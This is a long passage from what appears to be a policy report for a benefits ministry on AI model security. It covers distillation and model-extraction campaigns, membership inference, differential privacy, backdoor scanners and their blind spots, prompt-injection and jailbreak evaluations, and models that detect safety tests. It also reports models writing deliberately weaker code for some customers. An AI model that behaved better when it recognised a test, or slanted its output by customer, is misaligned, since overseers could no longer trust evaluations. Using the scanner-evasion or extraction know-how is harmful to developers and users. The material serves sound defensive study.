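The attacker knows the x values and p, and wants the d weights and the constant b, so there are d + 1 unknowns. Each answer gives one linear equation, and d + 1 independent equations are enough to find them all.

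If a form with zero in every box gets a probability of 12 per cent, then b = ln(0.12 ÷ 0.88), or about −1.99. If changing the first box to 1 raises the probability to 27 per cent, the right-hand side becomes ln(0.27 ÷ 0.73), or about −0.99, so w₁ is about 1. For a form with 30 boxes, an attacker can work out the whole model from 31 answers. A real system would probably reject a form full of zeros, but other claims work too, as long as they produce independent equations.

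Withholding the model's probability scores helps against theft, as it does against evasion, because the attacker then needs many more answers and gets only an approximate copy of the model. But people whose claims are rejected are entitled to know why, and a specific explanation reveals some of the information that the scores would.

### Why distilling a large model is approximate

A large language model has billions of weights arranged in nonlinear layers and usually returns text, not probabilities, so nobody can solve for its weights this way. Distillation instead trains another model, the student, to imitate the answers of the first, the teacher. *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (AsiaOne, 2026), a Reuters report, describes a 2024 project in which researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and had another OpenAI model translate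 them. The researchers used the resulting 10,750 examples to further train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B.

The student model learns how the teacher model responds to the questions the copier asked, and must extrapolate on others. It may also be too small to learn everything the teacher can do. Distillation therefore cannot reproduce all of a leading model's abilities, and the copier still needs advanced chips, AsiaOne reports.

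It is cheap, though. If a developer charges 15 dollars per million tokens of output, 10 million answers of 2,000 tokens each cost

10,000,000 × 2,000 × 15 ÷ 1,000,000 = 300,000 dollars.

This excludes the cost of the questions and of training the student, but it is still far less than the cost of developing a leading model. Answers that include the model's reasoning are the most valuable, because they teach the student how to reach a solution as well as the solution itself, so many developers hide or summarise that reasoning.

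### The accusations against Chinese laboratories

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic said that three Chinese laboratories had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. It attributed over 13 million of these to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. The same month, OpenAI told a US House committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around OpenAI's access restrictions, according to Just Security, an American law and policy journal.

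The numbers have since grown. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers seven laboratories and gives totals for five. The totals cover different periods, so the table also gives approximate daily averages.

| Laboratory | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | 151 million | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | 23 million | 250,000 |
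| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Z.AI (Zhipu) | 17 days in June and July | 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | 400,000 | 20,000 |

At the prices in the example above, Alibaba's exchanges would have cost about $4.5 million. The other two laboratories relied on resellers. According to Anthropic, SenseTime bought transcripts from companies that had recorded other people's conversations with Claude, and MiniMax used a shell company to set up its own reseller.

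Some of the victims were the laboratories' own customers. Anthropic found that Moonshot and DeepSeek had secretly forwarded customers' requests to Claude and presented the replies as their own models' work. One request contained working passwords for a Russian government database. Xiaomi also ran its users' saved conversations through Claude, including names, contact details and company data from hundreds of people. This is probably the dispute's most direct harm to ordinary users, and it would be just as harmful if distillation were legal.

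OpenAI took longer to accuse Moonshot. In July, soon after Moonshot released Kimi K3, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman thought it was too early to tell whether the company had distilled OpenAI's models, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI's Brockman Says Kimi K3 Is 'Pretty Good,' Won't Confirm Distillation*. On 30 September, OpenAI accused people linked to Moonshot of trying to extract its models' hidden reasoning. It had logged 16,000 attempts across 4,000 accounts, according to Downing (2026), in *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*. The number of attempts isn't comparable with Anthropic's totals, which count whole exchanges. OpenAI offered no hard evidence of the link to Moonshot, according to Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals 'novel' encryption bypass used in distillation attack*.

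The US government has gone further than the companies in some respects. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), White House science adviser Michael Kratsios said in July that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable model to develop K3. Anthropic's September account only weakly supports this, because in the ten-day sample of Moonshot's traffic it describes, the vast majority of requests went to the Opus models, not Fable. On 8 September, the NSA, the FBI and CISA accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens from American models since 2024, according to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026). CyberScoop reports that the agencies described distillation as the core of the companies' development strategy, "not merely a supplement".

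### The replies, and how much distillation explains

Most public replies have come from the Chinese government. *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) reports that Alibaba did not respond in June when the Chinese state newspaper Global Times asked about an earlier accusation by Anthropic. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) reports that China's Ministry of Commerce called the US agencies' claims groundless and threatened countermeasures if Washington acted on them. The ministry regards distillation as a neutral technique that American companies also use.

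That is true of the technique, and Anthropic agrees that distillation is a legitimate training method. It complains about false identities, stolen payment cards and the breach of its terms, which the ministry's general defence does not address. In private talks in Chengdu in July, Chinese officials were a little more flexible. According to AsiaOne, they told US officials they were open to acting where the conduct amounted to theft of intellectual property, but made no firm commitments.

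Anthropic's evidence includes IP addresses, account data, the timing of traffic and, in some cases, confirmation from other companies. Outsiders cannot check most of it. Anthropic also competes with the accused and supports limits on chip exports to China, which its findings help justify. Still, the claim that large-scale distillation took place is fairly strong, because several American companies have reported it and Chinese papers openly describe the technique. The exact totals are less certain.

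Sources disagree more about how much distillation has helped. A US official told Reuters that it was the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap with American ones. Two people familiar with Chinese developers described it as one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Recent delays fit either view. Z.AI missed its planned November release of GLM-5.5, partly because of better safeguards against distillation, according to an anonymous source in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). But the same month, Z.AI released GLM-5.4, a smaller model that the company says matches the performance of models three or four times its size. A US rule in force since 19 November also restricts Chinese companies' access to American chips in overseas data centres, which could delay GLM-5.5 further.

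Distillation is a poor way to achieve AI sovereignty. The Shanghai researchers warned that relying on it too heavily leaves developers dependent on breakthroughs by the makers of more advanced models. A country that distilled a foreign model would hold the weights of its own version but would still need the foreign supplier for the next improvement.

### Making distillation harder

Limits on individual accounts do little against a large campaign. Alibaba's campaign peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts. That is about 860 per account, which an automated coding tool might also produce. OpenAI logged an average of only four attempts per account. Anthropic therefore looks for patterns across accounts, such as shared payment methods and many near-identical prompts, and tries to trace the accounts to one organisation. It also summarises Claude's reasoning, prevents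 new accounts from editing the conversation that precedes it, and asks suspicious customers to prove their identity.

These measures also burden honest customers, who see less of the model's reasoning and may have to hand over identity documents. They can also lead a copier to switch to another company's model. Anthropic reports that Z.AI gave up trying to distil Fable's hacking skills and switched to an older Claude model and a rival American company's model because their safeguards were weaker. Sharing warnings between companies helps with this, and in April the White House planned to share its own intelligence with them. But no developer can control transcripts that a customer or reseller has already saved.

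### Recovering personal data from a model

*A Survey on Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (Zhao, Gong and Li, 2025) distinguishes between attacks that copy a model's abilities, attacks on its training data, and attacks on its prompts. Attacks on prompts matter to a ministry because operators often give a model hidden instructions, and any password in them may leak.

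Membership inference tests whether a particular person's record was in a model's training data. It works because models usually fit records they were trained on better than new ones. The attacker submits the person's record and checks whether the model is unusually confident about it. Attackers often train similar models of their own, with and without the record, to learn what level of confidence is unusual. They need to know most of the record already, so an employer or insurer is better placed to do this than a stranger.

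The average accuracy of such attacks can be misleading. Suppose an addiction clinic trains a model on 10,000 patients in a city of a million people. A test that flags 40 per cent of patients and 5 per cent of everyone else would flag 4,000 patients and 49,500 others, so only about 7 per cent of the people flagged would be patients. A stricter test that flags 2 per cent of patients and 0.01 per cent of everyone else would find far fewer patients, but it would flag 200 of them and only 99 others, so an employer could be fairly confident about each name on the list. A government that tests a model for this weakness should therefore measure how many people an attacker can identify with few mistakes.

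Language models can also repeat parts of their training data word for word. If a passage appears often enough in that data, the most probable continuation of its opening words may be the original text. An attacker supplies a likely opening, collects many continuations and keeps those to which the model assigns an unusually high probability. In 2020, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues recovered hundreds of passages from GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, including one person's name, address and phone number. Memorisation generally increases with the size of the model and the number of times a passage is repeated in the training data.

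Removing duplicates before training therefore helps, as does removing names and account numbers. It is safer still not to train on personal records when the model can look them up instead. The ministry's letter-summarising model needs to read a claimant's file while a caseworker is handling the case, but it does not have to be trained on the file. If the file is kept out of training, the ministry can use ordinary access controls to limit who sees it and can delete it later.

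### Differential privacy

Some models have to learn from personal records, and differential privacy limits how much any one person's data can affect the result. Let M be a training procedure that includes some randomness, and let D and D′ be two datasets that differ only in one person's record. M is ε-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible resulting models,

P[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × P[M(D′) ∈ S]

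A smaller ε means stronger privacy. With ε = 1, the factor is e, or about 2.7, so a result that has a 1 per cent chance without someone's record has at most a 2.7 per cent chance with it. The same limit applies to anything an attacker does with the model. A membership test that wrongly flags 0.01 per cent of non-patients could flag at most 0.027 per cent of the clinic's patients, or about three people instead of 200.

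To make a model differentially private, the training program limits how much each record can change the weights at each step, then adds random noise. Most methods also allow a very small probability, called δ, that the privacy guarantee does not hold.

The noise makes the model less accurate, especially for small groups. If a ministry publishes the number of fraud cases in a district with the standard noise for ε = 1, the figure is off by one on average. That is trivial for 10,000 cases but an error of 25 per cent for four. Training has a similar problem, because a model cannot learn much from four unusual claims if each claim is allowed to change it only slightly. The loss of accuracy is large for language models. In 2025, Google released VaultGemma, a model with a billion parameters trained from scratch with ε of at most 2, and judged that it performed about as well as ordinary models from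 about five years earlier. Its guarantee applies to each stretch of 1,024 tokens separately, so someone whose details appear in many stretches gets weaker protection.

Retraining on the same data also weakens the privacy guarantee. If the ministry retrains its classifier on the same claims four times a year with ε = 1 each time, the total is ε = 4, and the factor rises from 2.7 to about 55. To avoid this, the ministry would have to retrain less often or add more noise. Some loss of accuracy is worth accepting for a model that outsiders can query about addiction or fraud, but probably not for a triage model that only a hospital's own radiologists can reach, where each error may harm a patient.

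### Whether the state should protect private companies' models

AI companies have strong commercial reasons to guard their models without taxpayers' help, but Nevo argues in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that market forces will not be enough on their own. One reason is that a company bears only part of the loss from a theft. Suppose the theft of a model would cost its owner €200 million and the public another €800 million, through fraud and other attacks that the copy makes easier. A security measure that lowers the yearly chance of theft by 10 percentage points would then save the owner €20 million a year on average, and society as a whole €100 million. If the measure costs €50 million a year, the owner will not buy it, even though it would save society more than that.

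This argument supports requiring or subsidising better security for models whose theft would endanger the public. It does not apply to every commercial model, and it makes no sense for one whose developer has published the weights. The argument is strongest for defending against foreign intelligence services, because a company cannot be expected to match a state's resources and has no intelligence service to warn it.

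The case for state action against distillation is weaker. Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at SenseTime, told Global Times that Anthropic was trying to maintain a monopoly. He has an interest, since Anthropic later accused SenseTime too, but his objection deserves an answer. OpenAI and Anthropic both restrict the use of their models' output to train competing models, which affects Estonian and American start-ups as much as Chinese laboratories. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are also working together against distillation, according to a Bloomberg report cited by Fudan University in Shanghai. If rivals jointly decide which customers look suspicious, they could also shut out legitimate competitors. The companies also trained their own models partly on text whose authors never gave permission.

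Countries also have different interests in preventing distillation. The United States has leading developers to protect, and its national security memorandum NSPM-11 mentions distillation. A country without such developers may gain from distillation, which makes capable models cheaper for its hospitals and schools. But it also bears some of the risk because, according to Anthropic, a distilled copy does not keep the original model's safeguards.

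A state can avoid much of the problem by regulating harmful conduct instead of distillation itself. Opening accounts with stolen cards, using other people's passwords and secretly forwarding customers' data are harmful whatever the purpose, and most countries already have laws against them. Companies can enforce their terms of service in the civil courts, where a judge can consider whether a ban on training competing models is fair. If companies want to share lists of suspected distillers, a competition authority should be able to inspect the lists, and customers who lose access should be able to appeal.

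## Testing a model before relying on it

Signatures and filters do not guarantee a sound model, so a buyer should test a model before depending on it. The checks it has to pass are called an acceptance test. Suppose the benefits ministry wants to replace the language model that summarises claimants' letters and has found a foreign open-weight model that would be much cheaper to run.

### An acceptance test, step by step

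The ministry starts by writing down the intended use. The model will read letters in two languages and enter the sender, date and monthly rent in a form. It will have no access to email or payments. The ministry also sets pass marks, such as getting the rent wrong in no more than one letter in 200. It should set them before anyone sees a result, because officials may want to lower a pass mark once a cheap model has missed it.

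Staff then verify the files by checking their hash and signature, and trace which earlier models the developer built on. A model sold under a domestic company's name may be an adapted foreign one. Townsend (2026), in *Think You’ve Eliminated Chinese AI?*, reports new research showing that country-of-origin labels can hide what a model inherited from others. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), which took part in a joint congressional investigation of Chinese models, warns that companies can download a model once, rename it and build it into other products without disclosing its origin.

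Staff measure normal performance by running the model on letters that caseworkers have already processed by hand. Public tests are less informative because the model may have trained on the answers. The Chinese developer Z.ai placed the coding ability of its open-weight model GLM-5.2 between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. But the model did significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6 on a private software test, according to *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), NIST's testing centre for AI. Before running its own tests, CAISI tries to reproduce some of a developer's published scores, because a large difference may mean that the testers have set up the model incorrectly.

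Next, a red team attacks the model with methods adapted to its defences, as Nasr and colleagues did. The ministry then searches for backdoors. Finally, it tests the complete system, with the form, filters, database and permissions that staff will use, because these determine how much harm a successful attack can do. For this kind of test, CAISI has used AgentDojo, an open-source set of four simulated settings (an office workspace, travel booking, banking and the messaging service Slack) where an agent can use tools. The ministry could build a copy of its own system with invented claimants.

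| Step | Minimum access | What further access adds |
|---|---|---|
| State the intended use | None | Nothing |
| Verify the files | Weights and the developer's signature | Training records show which data and earlier models the developer used |
| Measure normal performance | Answers only | Training records show whether the test questions were in the data |
| Attack the model | Answers only | Weights let testers calculate the most damaging inputs |
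| Search for backdoors | Weights, for most methods | A clean earlier version gives a baseline for comparison |
| Test the complete system | The installed system and its logs | Weights let testers watch the model's internal activity |

If a supplier sells access to a model's answers but not the model itself, the ministry cannot check the model's files or carry out most backdoor searches. The supplier could also change the model after it passes the test, so the ministry should require the supplier to announce changes and should repeat the test after each one. Few suppliers provide training records, and even developers who publish their models' weights usually withhold the training data.

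### What a perfect score leaves open

Suppose a government chatbot answers 3,000 random questions without a single harmful reply. If its true failure rate is p, and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)^3,000. Setting this to 5 per cent gives the highest failure rate that is still compatible with the result at 95 per cent confidence:

(1 − p)^3,000 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/3,000) ≈ 0.001, or 0.1 per cent

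If the chatbot receives 10 million queries a day, it could still fail up to 10,000 times a day despite its perfect score. As a rule of thumb, the upper limit on the failure rate is 3 divided by the number of trials, so lowering the limit to 100 failures a day would take 300,000 trials without a failure. A ministry could run that many only if a program graded the answers, and the program would also make mistakes.

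The calculation also assumes that the test questions resemble the ones people will ask. Three thousand rewordings of 100 letters are not 3,000 independent trials, because a model that handles one version will probably handle the others. NIST's guidance AI 800-3 recommends that evaluators explicitly adopt a statistical model when they analyse their results, which would at least make such assumptions visible.

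Random testing is almost useless against a backdoor. Suppose the trigger is a string of eight lowercase letters. There are 26^8, or about 209 billion, such strings, so the chance that a million random guesses include the right one is

1,000,000 ÷ 208,827,064,576 ≈ 0.0000048, or about 5 in a million

At 1,000 answers a second, trying every string would take more than six years. The testers in this example also know the trigger's length and alphabet, which makes their search easier than a real one. A real trigger could be a phrase, a file path or a topic, and testers might not recognise the harmful behaviour when it appeared.

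Some models can also recognise when they are being tested. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that DeepSeek's V4 Pro wrote in its reasoning during one safety test that the scenario was probably fictional. Within a few months, Chinese models went from almost no awareness of being tested to nearly the level of American models. A model that behaves better when it detects a test could pass every step and still fail in use. Testers can make detection harder by using real letters with the names changed, but they cannot be sure that the model has not recognised the test.

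### How backdoor searches work

Most backdoor searches try to recover the trigger, look for oddities in the weights or examine the model's internal activity. The largest effort to develop such methods was TrojAI, a programme run by IARPA, the research agency for the American intelligence services. It started in 2020 with finding backdoors, and two years later IARPA extended it to removing them as well. NIST hosted a public leaderboard, and evaluators tested the competing detectors on models withheld from the research teams.

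To recover a trigger from an image classifier, for example, a program pastes a faint patch onto many pictures and uses the gradient to adjust the patch until the classifier gives nearly all of them the same chosen answer. It repeats this for every possible answer. A large enough patch will fool almost any classifier, but if one answer needs a far smaller patch than the others, the model may have a backdoor. In *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*, Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) call this method trigger inversion. They judge it arguably the most successful method in the TrojAI competitions, especially as models grew, although it requires a lot of computing.

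Weight analysis compares statistics of a model's weights with those of models known to be clean. It is faster because it does not run the model. It worked best on small models, and in large, complex ones the traces of a backdoor were too faint to stand out.

Examining internal activity means recording the numbers that pass through the network while it processes an input. In one experiment that Matsuoka describes, a simple classifier trained on this activity detected when a backdoored model was about to misbehave. It scored above 99 per cent on AUROC, the probability that a detector scores a random bad case higher than a random good one. The researchers did not need to know the trigger, but the detector only works once a trigger has appeared, so it is more useful as an alarm on a running system than as an acceptance test.

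A tester can recognise a trigger inside a model without knowing how to disable it. *LLM Forensics* (2026), a study from the French institute Inria, examined models that switched from English to French or German after a trigger. The researchers split the models' internal activity into many features. Some of these distinguished triggered prompts from others almost perfectly, but they did not necessarily control the switch. Turning off certain other features suppressed the switch.

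### What TrojAI found

Detection methods that worked on images often failed on language, and the TrojAI teams had to do a lot of work to adapt a detector to each new kind of model. A government therefore cannot assume that a scanner that works well on face recognition models will work on a chatbot.

Reese and colleagues also found "natural" trojans, weaknesses that act like backdoors although nobody planted them. For example, a classifier trained on images that show cows only on grass may treat grass as a sign of a cow. An attacker can exploit such a shortcut much as they would a planted trigger. A ministry that recovers a trigger has therefore found a security problem, but it has not shown that anyone tampered with the model.

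No team found a reliable way to remove a backdoor without damaging the model. The methods they tried reduced the threat, but defenders could not be sure they had removed it completely. Matsuoka mentions a newer form of adversarial training that removed backdoors better in the models tested and did not require knowing the trigger, but it does not guarantee removal either. A ministry that finds a backdoor should normally reject the model rather than try to repair it.

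Reese and colleagues are most pessimistic about large language models. They call traditional detection methods obsolete for these models because so many inputs are possible and triggers can be so subtle. They recommend that organisations set up a red team or certification body and combine its tests with filters, continuous monitoring, and checks on data and provenance.

### Scanners for language models

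Less than two weeks after the TrojAI report, Microsoft announced a scanner that makes this judgement look too pessimistic for simple backdoors. The scanner exploits memorisation, which also lets attackers extract personal data. It has the suspect model produce text without a prompt, looks for fragments of poisoned training data in that text, and tests whether any of them acts as a trigger. It doesn't require knowing the trigger or the planted behaviour in advance.

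According to Matsuoka, the scanner detected 36 of 41 models with a backdoor that produced a fixed output, and flagged none of 13 clean models. By the same calculation as for the chatbot, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 21 per cent. The scanner also recovered a working trigger for most but not all of six models with a backdoor that made them write insecure code, an output that varies from case to case. The largest model tested had 14 billion parameters.

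The method depends on the trigger appearing in the model's output. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested this with a backdoor triggered by a topic, an obsession with a fictional franchise such as Harry Potter. Only one of the 512 texts that the model produced without a prompt was related to that topic. This is a serious gap in the method, because a topic has no fixed wording for the model to memorise.

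*MetaBackdoor* (2026) describes a backdoor triggered by the length of the input, not its wording, so any sufficiently long letter could set it off. The researchers tried BAIT, a scanner that works without access to the weights and looks for abnormal outputs instead of the trigger. It flagged neither the clean models nor the backdoored ones. Another method, STRIP, makes small changes to an input and checks whether the answers remain suspiciously uniform. It worked only when the test inputs were long enough to set off the backdoor.

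Other scanners have had more trouble with false alarms. The one in *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) correctly labelled three backdoored models, but it also marked all five clean models as suspicious. Its top category did separate the two groups, but a ministry that rejected every suspicious model would have rejected all the clean ones too. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a scanner that compares a fine-tuned model's weights with the original's. The scanner wrongly flagged two of six clean models because their developers had trained them in smaller steps than those used for the clean models that set the alarm threshold. After a correction for the overall size of the changes, it flagged no clean models and still caught every backdoored model in that run.

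| Scanner | Backdoored models caught | Clean models flagged | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 36 of 41, for fixed outputs | 0 of 13 | Triggers without fixed wording |
| BAIT, as tested in *MetaBackdoor* | None, for length triggers | None | Assumes an abnormal output that it can find |
| *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* | 3 of 3 | 5 of 5 marked suspicious | Clears no model |
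| *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* | All | 2 of 6, then 0 of 6 | Needs the original model and clean comparisons |

These scores are not comparable, because each team planted its own backdoors. The researchers also knew which models were backdoored, and could adjust their scanners until the results looked right. An intelligence service could run the published scanners on its own backdoored model and change the backdoor until they missed it. A positive result is therefore much more informative than a negative one. The ministry should still run two or three scanners that work differently, since the effort is small compared with the harm a backdoored model could do.

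### American tests of Chinese models

Few ministries could carry out all these steps alone, and most will rely partly on tests by larger governments. In September 2025, CAISI's first major evaluation of a foreign developer compared three models from China's DeepSeek with four American models: OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4. The evaluation used 19 benchmarks, some public and some private.

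Agents built on R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model, were on average 12 times as likely to follow injected instructions as agents built on leading American models, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. In a simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away passwords. The ratio needs a base rate to be useful, because it would be the same whether the DeepSeek agents followed 12 per cent of such instructions and the American agents 1 per cent, or 60 per cent and 5 per cent.

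With a common jailbreak, R1-0528 complied with 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models. Jailbreaking matters less to the benefits ministry than hijacking, because its caseworkers are unlikely to make such requests. CAISI points out that anyone who runs an open-weight model can remove its safeguards, so these tests show only how much misuse is possible through prompts.

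The test of political narratives used 190 questions on Chinese history and politics, according to iHLS's *Study Flags Security Gaps and CCP Alignment in Chinese DeepSeek AI Models*. DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Communist Party narratives as the American ones, though the rates were fairly low. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reports that DeepSeek's V3.1 repeated such narratives in 5 per cent of answers in English and 12 per cent in Chinese, compared with 2 to 3 per cent for American models.

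Language made a larger difference in CAISI's next evaluation, of Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking. CAISI found that the model's answers agreed with about 26 per cent of the party's talking points when it was questioned in Chinese but 7 per cent in English, and that it was minimally censored in Spanish and Arabic. These scores are not comparable with DeepSeek's from the first report because they come from a larger set of questions. A government should run such tests in the languages its citizens use.

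By July 2026, the security gap had narrowed. CAISI tried 31 publicly known hijacking attacks on GLM-5.2, with four malicious tasks and instructions hidden in emails, calendar entries and documents, and none succeeded. CAISI then used an automated red team that adapted its attacks to each model. GLM-5.2 withstood more attempts than the other open-weight models but fewer than the closed American ones. This test covered only one malicious task and one hiding place, with five runs, so the ranking is tentative.

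GLM-5.2's safeguards against misuse were uneven. It refused most of 30 hacking requests that stated a malicious purpose, even when CAISI added a jailbreak. But it refused none of ten tasks that involved building a working attack on a web browser's code and stated no malicious purpose. It also answered sensitive biological questions more often than the American models, though less often than other Chinese models.

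CAISI tested the Chinese and American models under somewhat different conditions. It ran the Chinese models on its own servers without extra protection, but used the American models through their developers' services, with the developers' filters switched on. A ministry that downloads a model would get it without filters but could add its own, so the figures exaggerate the disadvantage of an open-weight model in a well-designed system.

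### Political wording and insecure code

More troublingly, a model may treat some users worse than others. In May 2026, the American defence contractor Booz Allen tested four Chinese models and Claude Opus 4.6 on programming tasks. The company kept the task the same but changed a line in the prompt describing who the code was for, such as a US federal agency, a Uyghur human rights group or a football club.

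Booz Allen's *What's in America's Code?* reports that three of the four Chinese models produced more vulnerable code when the customer was a US federal agency, with increases of 130, 20 and 5 per cent. Kimi K2.5 and Claude showed no increase. None inserted a backdoor, but standard security scanners missed many of the flaws. *Chinese AI Model Writes More Hackable Code* (Arghire, 2026) reports that a separate test in October found that code Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder wrote for a US defence contractor was 19 per cent more likely to be hackable. Booz Allen also cites 2025 research by the security company CrowdStrike, which found that trigger words changed average code quality.

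Several teams have now found some effect, so it is probably not pure chance, but its size is uncertain. Booz Allen could score only 1,016 of its 3,389 runs because of refusals. If a model refused different tasks for different customers, the remaining programs may not be comparable. Booz Allen also writes that the Chinese models refused every request aimed at China while accepting identical ones aimed at Russia, but its chart shows no average refusal rate above 80 per cent.

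Booz Allen's advice on testing is sounder. It notes that most companies run each prompt once before they buy. Suppose a model writes a serious flaw into 10 per cent of programs normally, and into 20 per cent when the prompt mentions the government. A tester who ran each prompt once would see no flaw in either program 72 per cent of the time (0.9 × 0.8). To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference, testers would need to run each prompt about 200 times. Booz Allen repeated key tests up to 15 times, so it can detect an effect of this size only by combining results from many tasks.

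Testers should also read the model's reasoning where the supplier provides it. When MiniMax M2.5 was asked for air-defence software, its reasoning referred to a rule against military assistance, but it wrote the program anyway. The program relied on six software components that did not exist. A tester who saw only the code would have known that it was poor, but not that a political or military rule might be involved.

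### A government testing its rivals

The US government has an interest in these results. When CAISI published the DeepSeek evaluation, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that "American AI dominates" and called reliance on foreign AI dangerous. The centre is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, its duties include looking for backdoors in adversaries' systems and ensuring "U.S. dominance" of international standards. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* says the centre likely has a political agenda of its own.

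This is a reason to check the findings, but the evidence so far does not suggest that CAISI invents them. CAISI reported that GLM-5.2 resisted every public hijacking attack, even though this did not help the American case. British results also agree with some of its figures. CAISI judged GLM-5.2's hacking ability similar to that of an American model released four months earlier, and UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, put leading Chinese open-weight models four to seven months behind. The two institutes tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 together in July. But the British tests measure what the models can do, so they do not confirm the American figures on hijacking or political narratives, which depend more on the choice of questions.

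Bias is more likely to enter through what a government decides to test. A ministry that needs to hold the weights would want to know how GLM-5.2 compares with American and European open-weight models, not just with closed American services. Keeping test questions private stops developers from training on the answers, but it also stops outsiders from checking whether the questions are fair. Evaluators could let a few foreign institutes inspect the questions in confidence. Smaller states could also share the work of testing, for instance through the evaluation capacity that the EU is planning.

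Accurate test results can still be misread. If a model follows instructions in a planted email or complies with a jailbreak, its defences are weak, but that is not evidence of sabotage. The simplest explanation is that its developer spent less on them. The findings on insecure code look more suspicious because the harm depends on who the customer is, but they may also have an innocent cause. Training a model to avoid topics the Chinese government dislikes could make it less reliable whenever related words appear, much as the cow classifier learned to rely on grass. Nobody has shown whether this or sabotage explains the findings.

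If testing finds a weakness, the ministry has to fix it, work around it or reject the model, whether or not anyone intended it. The developer's intentions matter more when judging what the tests may have missed. Careless developers do not hide their mistakes from scanners, so a clean result for their models is fairly reassuring. A hostile developer would have prepared for the test, so the ministry should give a clean result less weight and limit what the model can do.

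## Assessing the risks of depending on foreign AI

Depending on a foreign AI supplier carries four risks. The supplier's government may order it to withdraw a model, so even one that has passed every test can become unavailable the next day. A foreign state may also have legal power over the supplier and the data it holds. The model may behave in hidden or slanted ways, and the customer may be unable to inspect or repair it.

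These risks need different remedies. A ministry can keep a fallback in case the service is withdrawn, protect data by not sending it to the supplier, test for slanted behaviour, and hold the weights and employ people who can retrain them so that repairs are possible. A remedy for one risk may not reduce another. For example, a second American supplier is a useful fallback if the first goes bankrupt, but both have to obey American law.

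### The June 2026 export controls

The clearest case of withdrawal so far involves two versions of the same model, which Anthropic released on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards against misuse. Mythos 5 had fewer, and Anthropic offered it only to a small group of organisations in Project Glasswing, its defensive cybersecurity programme. On 12 June, the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence for any foreign person's access to either model. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the requirement covered foreigners living in the United States and the company's own foreign employees.

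Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both Fable and Mythos for everyone, including its American customers. Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* that the company's older models, including Opus 4.8, kept working.

The letter cited national security but gave no details. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the order to a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable's safeguards and used the model to find several software vulnerabilities. In one case, Fable also wrote code showing how to exploit the vulnerability. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, compared the result to a working cyber weapon. Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) reports his claim that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic considered the problem minor. It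 reported that every other model it tested could write the same code, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7.

Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but some officials seem to have reached a similar view. The law professor Théodore Christakis, in *The Anthropic episode*, cites a New York Times report that some of those involved later regarded the document behind the alarm as misleading. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the bureau that administers export controls, defended the order before a House committee in July. According to S&P Global (2026), he testified that the order rested on the government's own risk evaluation and named CAISI as the body that makes such assessments.

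On 26 June, the Commerce Department let trusted partners use Mythos 5 again. Its list of partners covered more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. The department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic began restoring Fable worldwide the next day. In return, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on protocols for future models and report malicious activity. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick kept the option of reimposing the controls, according to Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*.

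Allies of the United States were not exempt from the controls. Canadians needed a licence just as Russians did, and foreign members of Project Glasswing were still waiting for Mythos 5 when the controls ended. *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026) reports that some early testers, including the American companies Cisco and Dragos, kept an older preview of Mythos throughout, while the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, lost its access.

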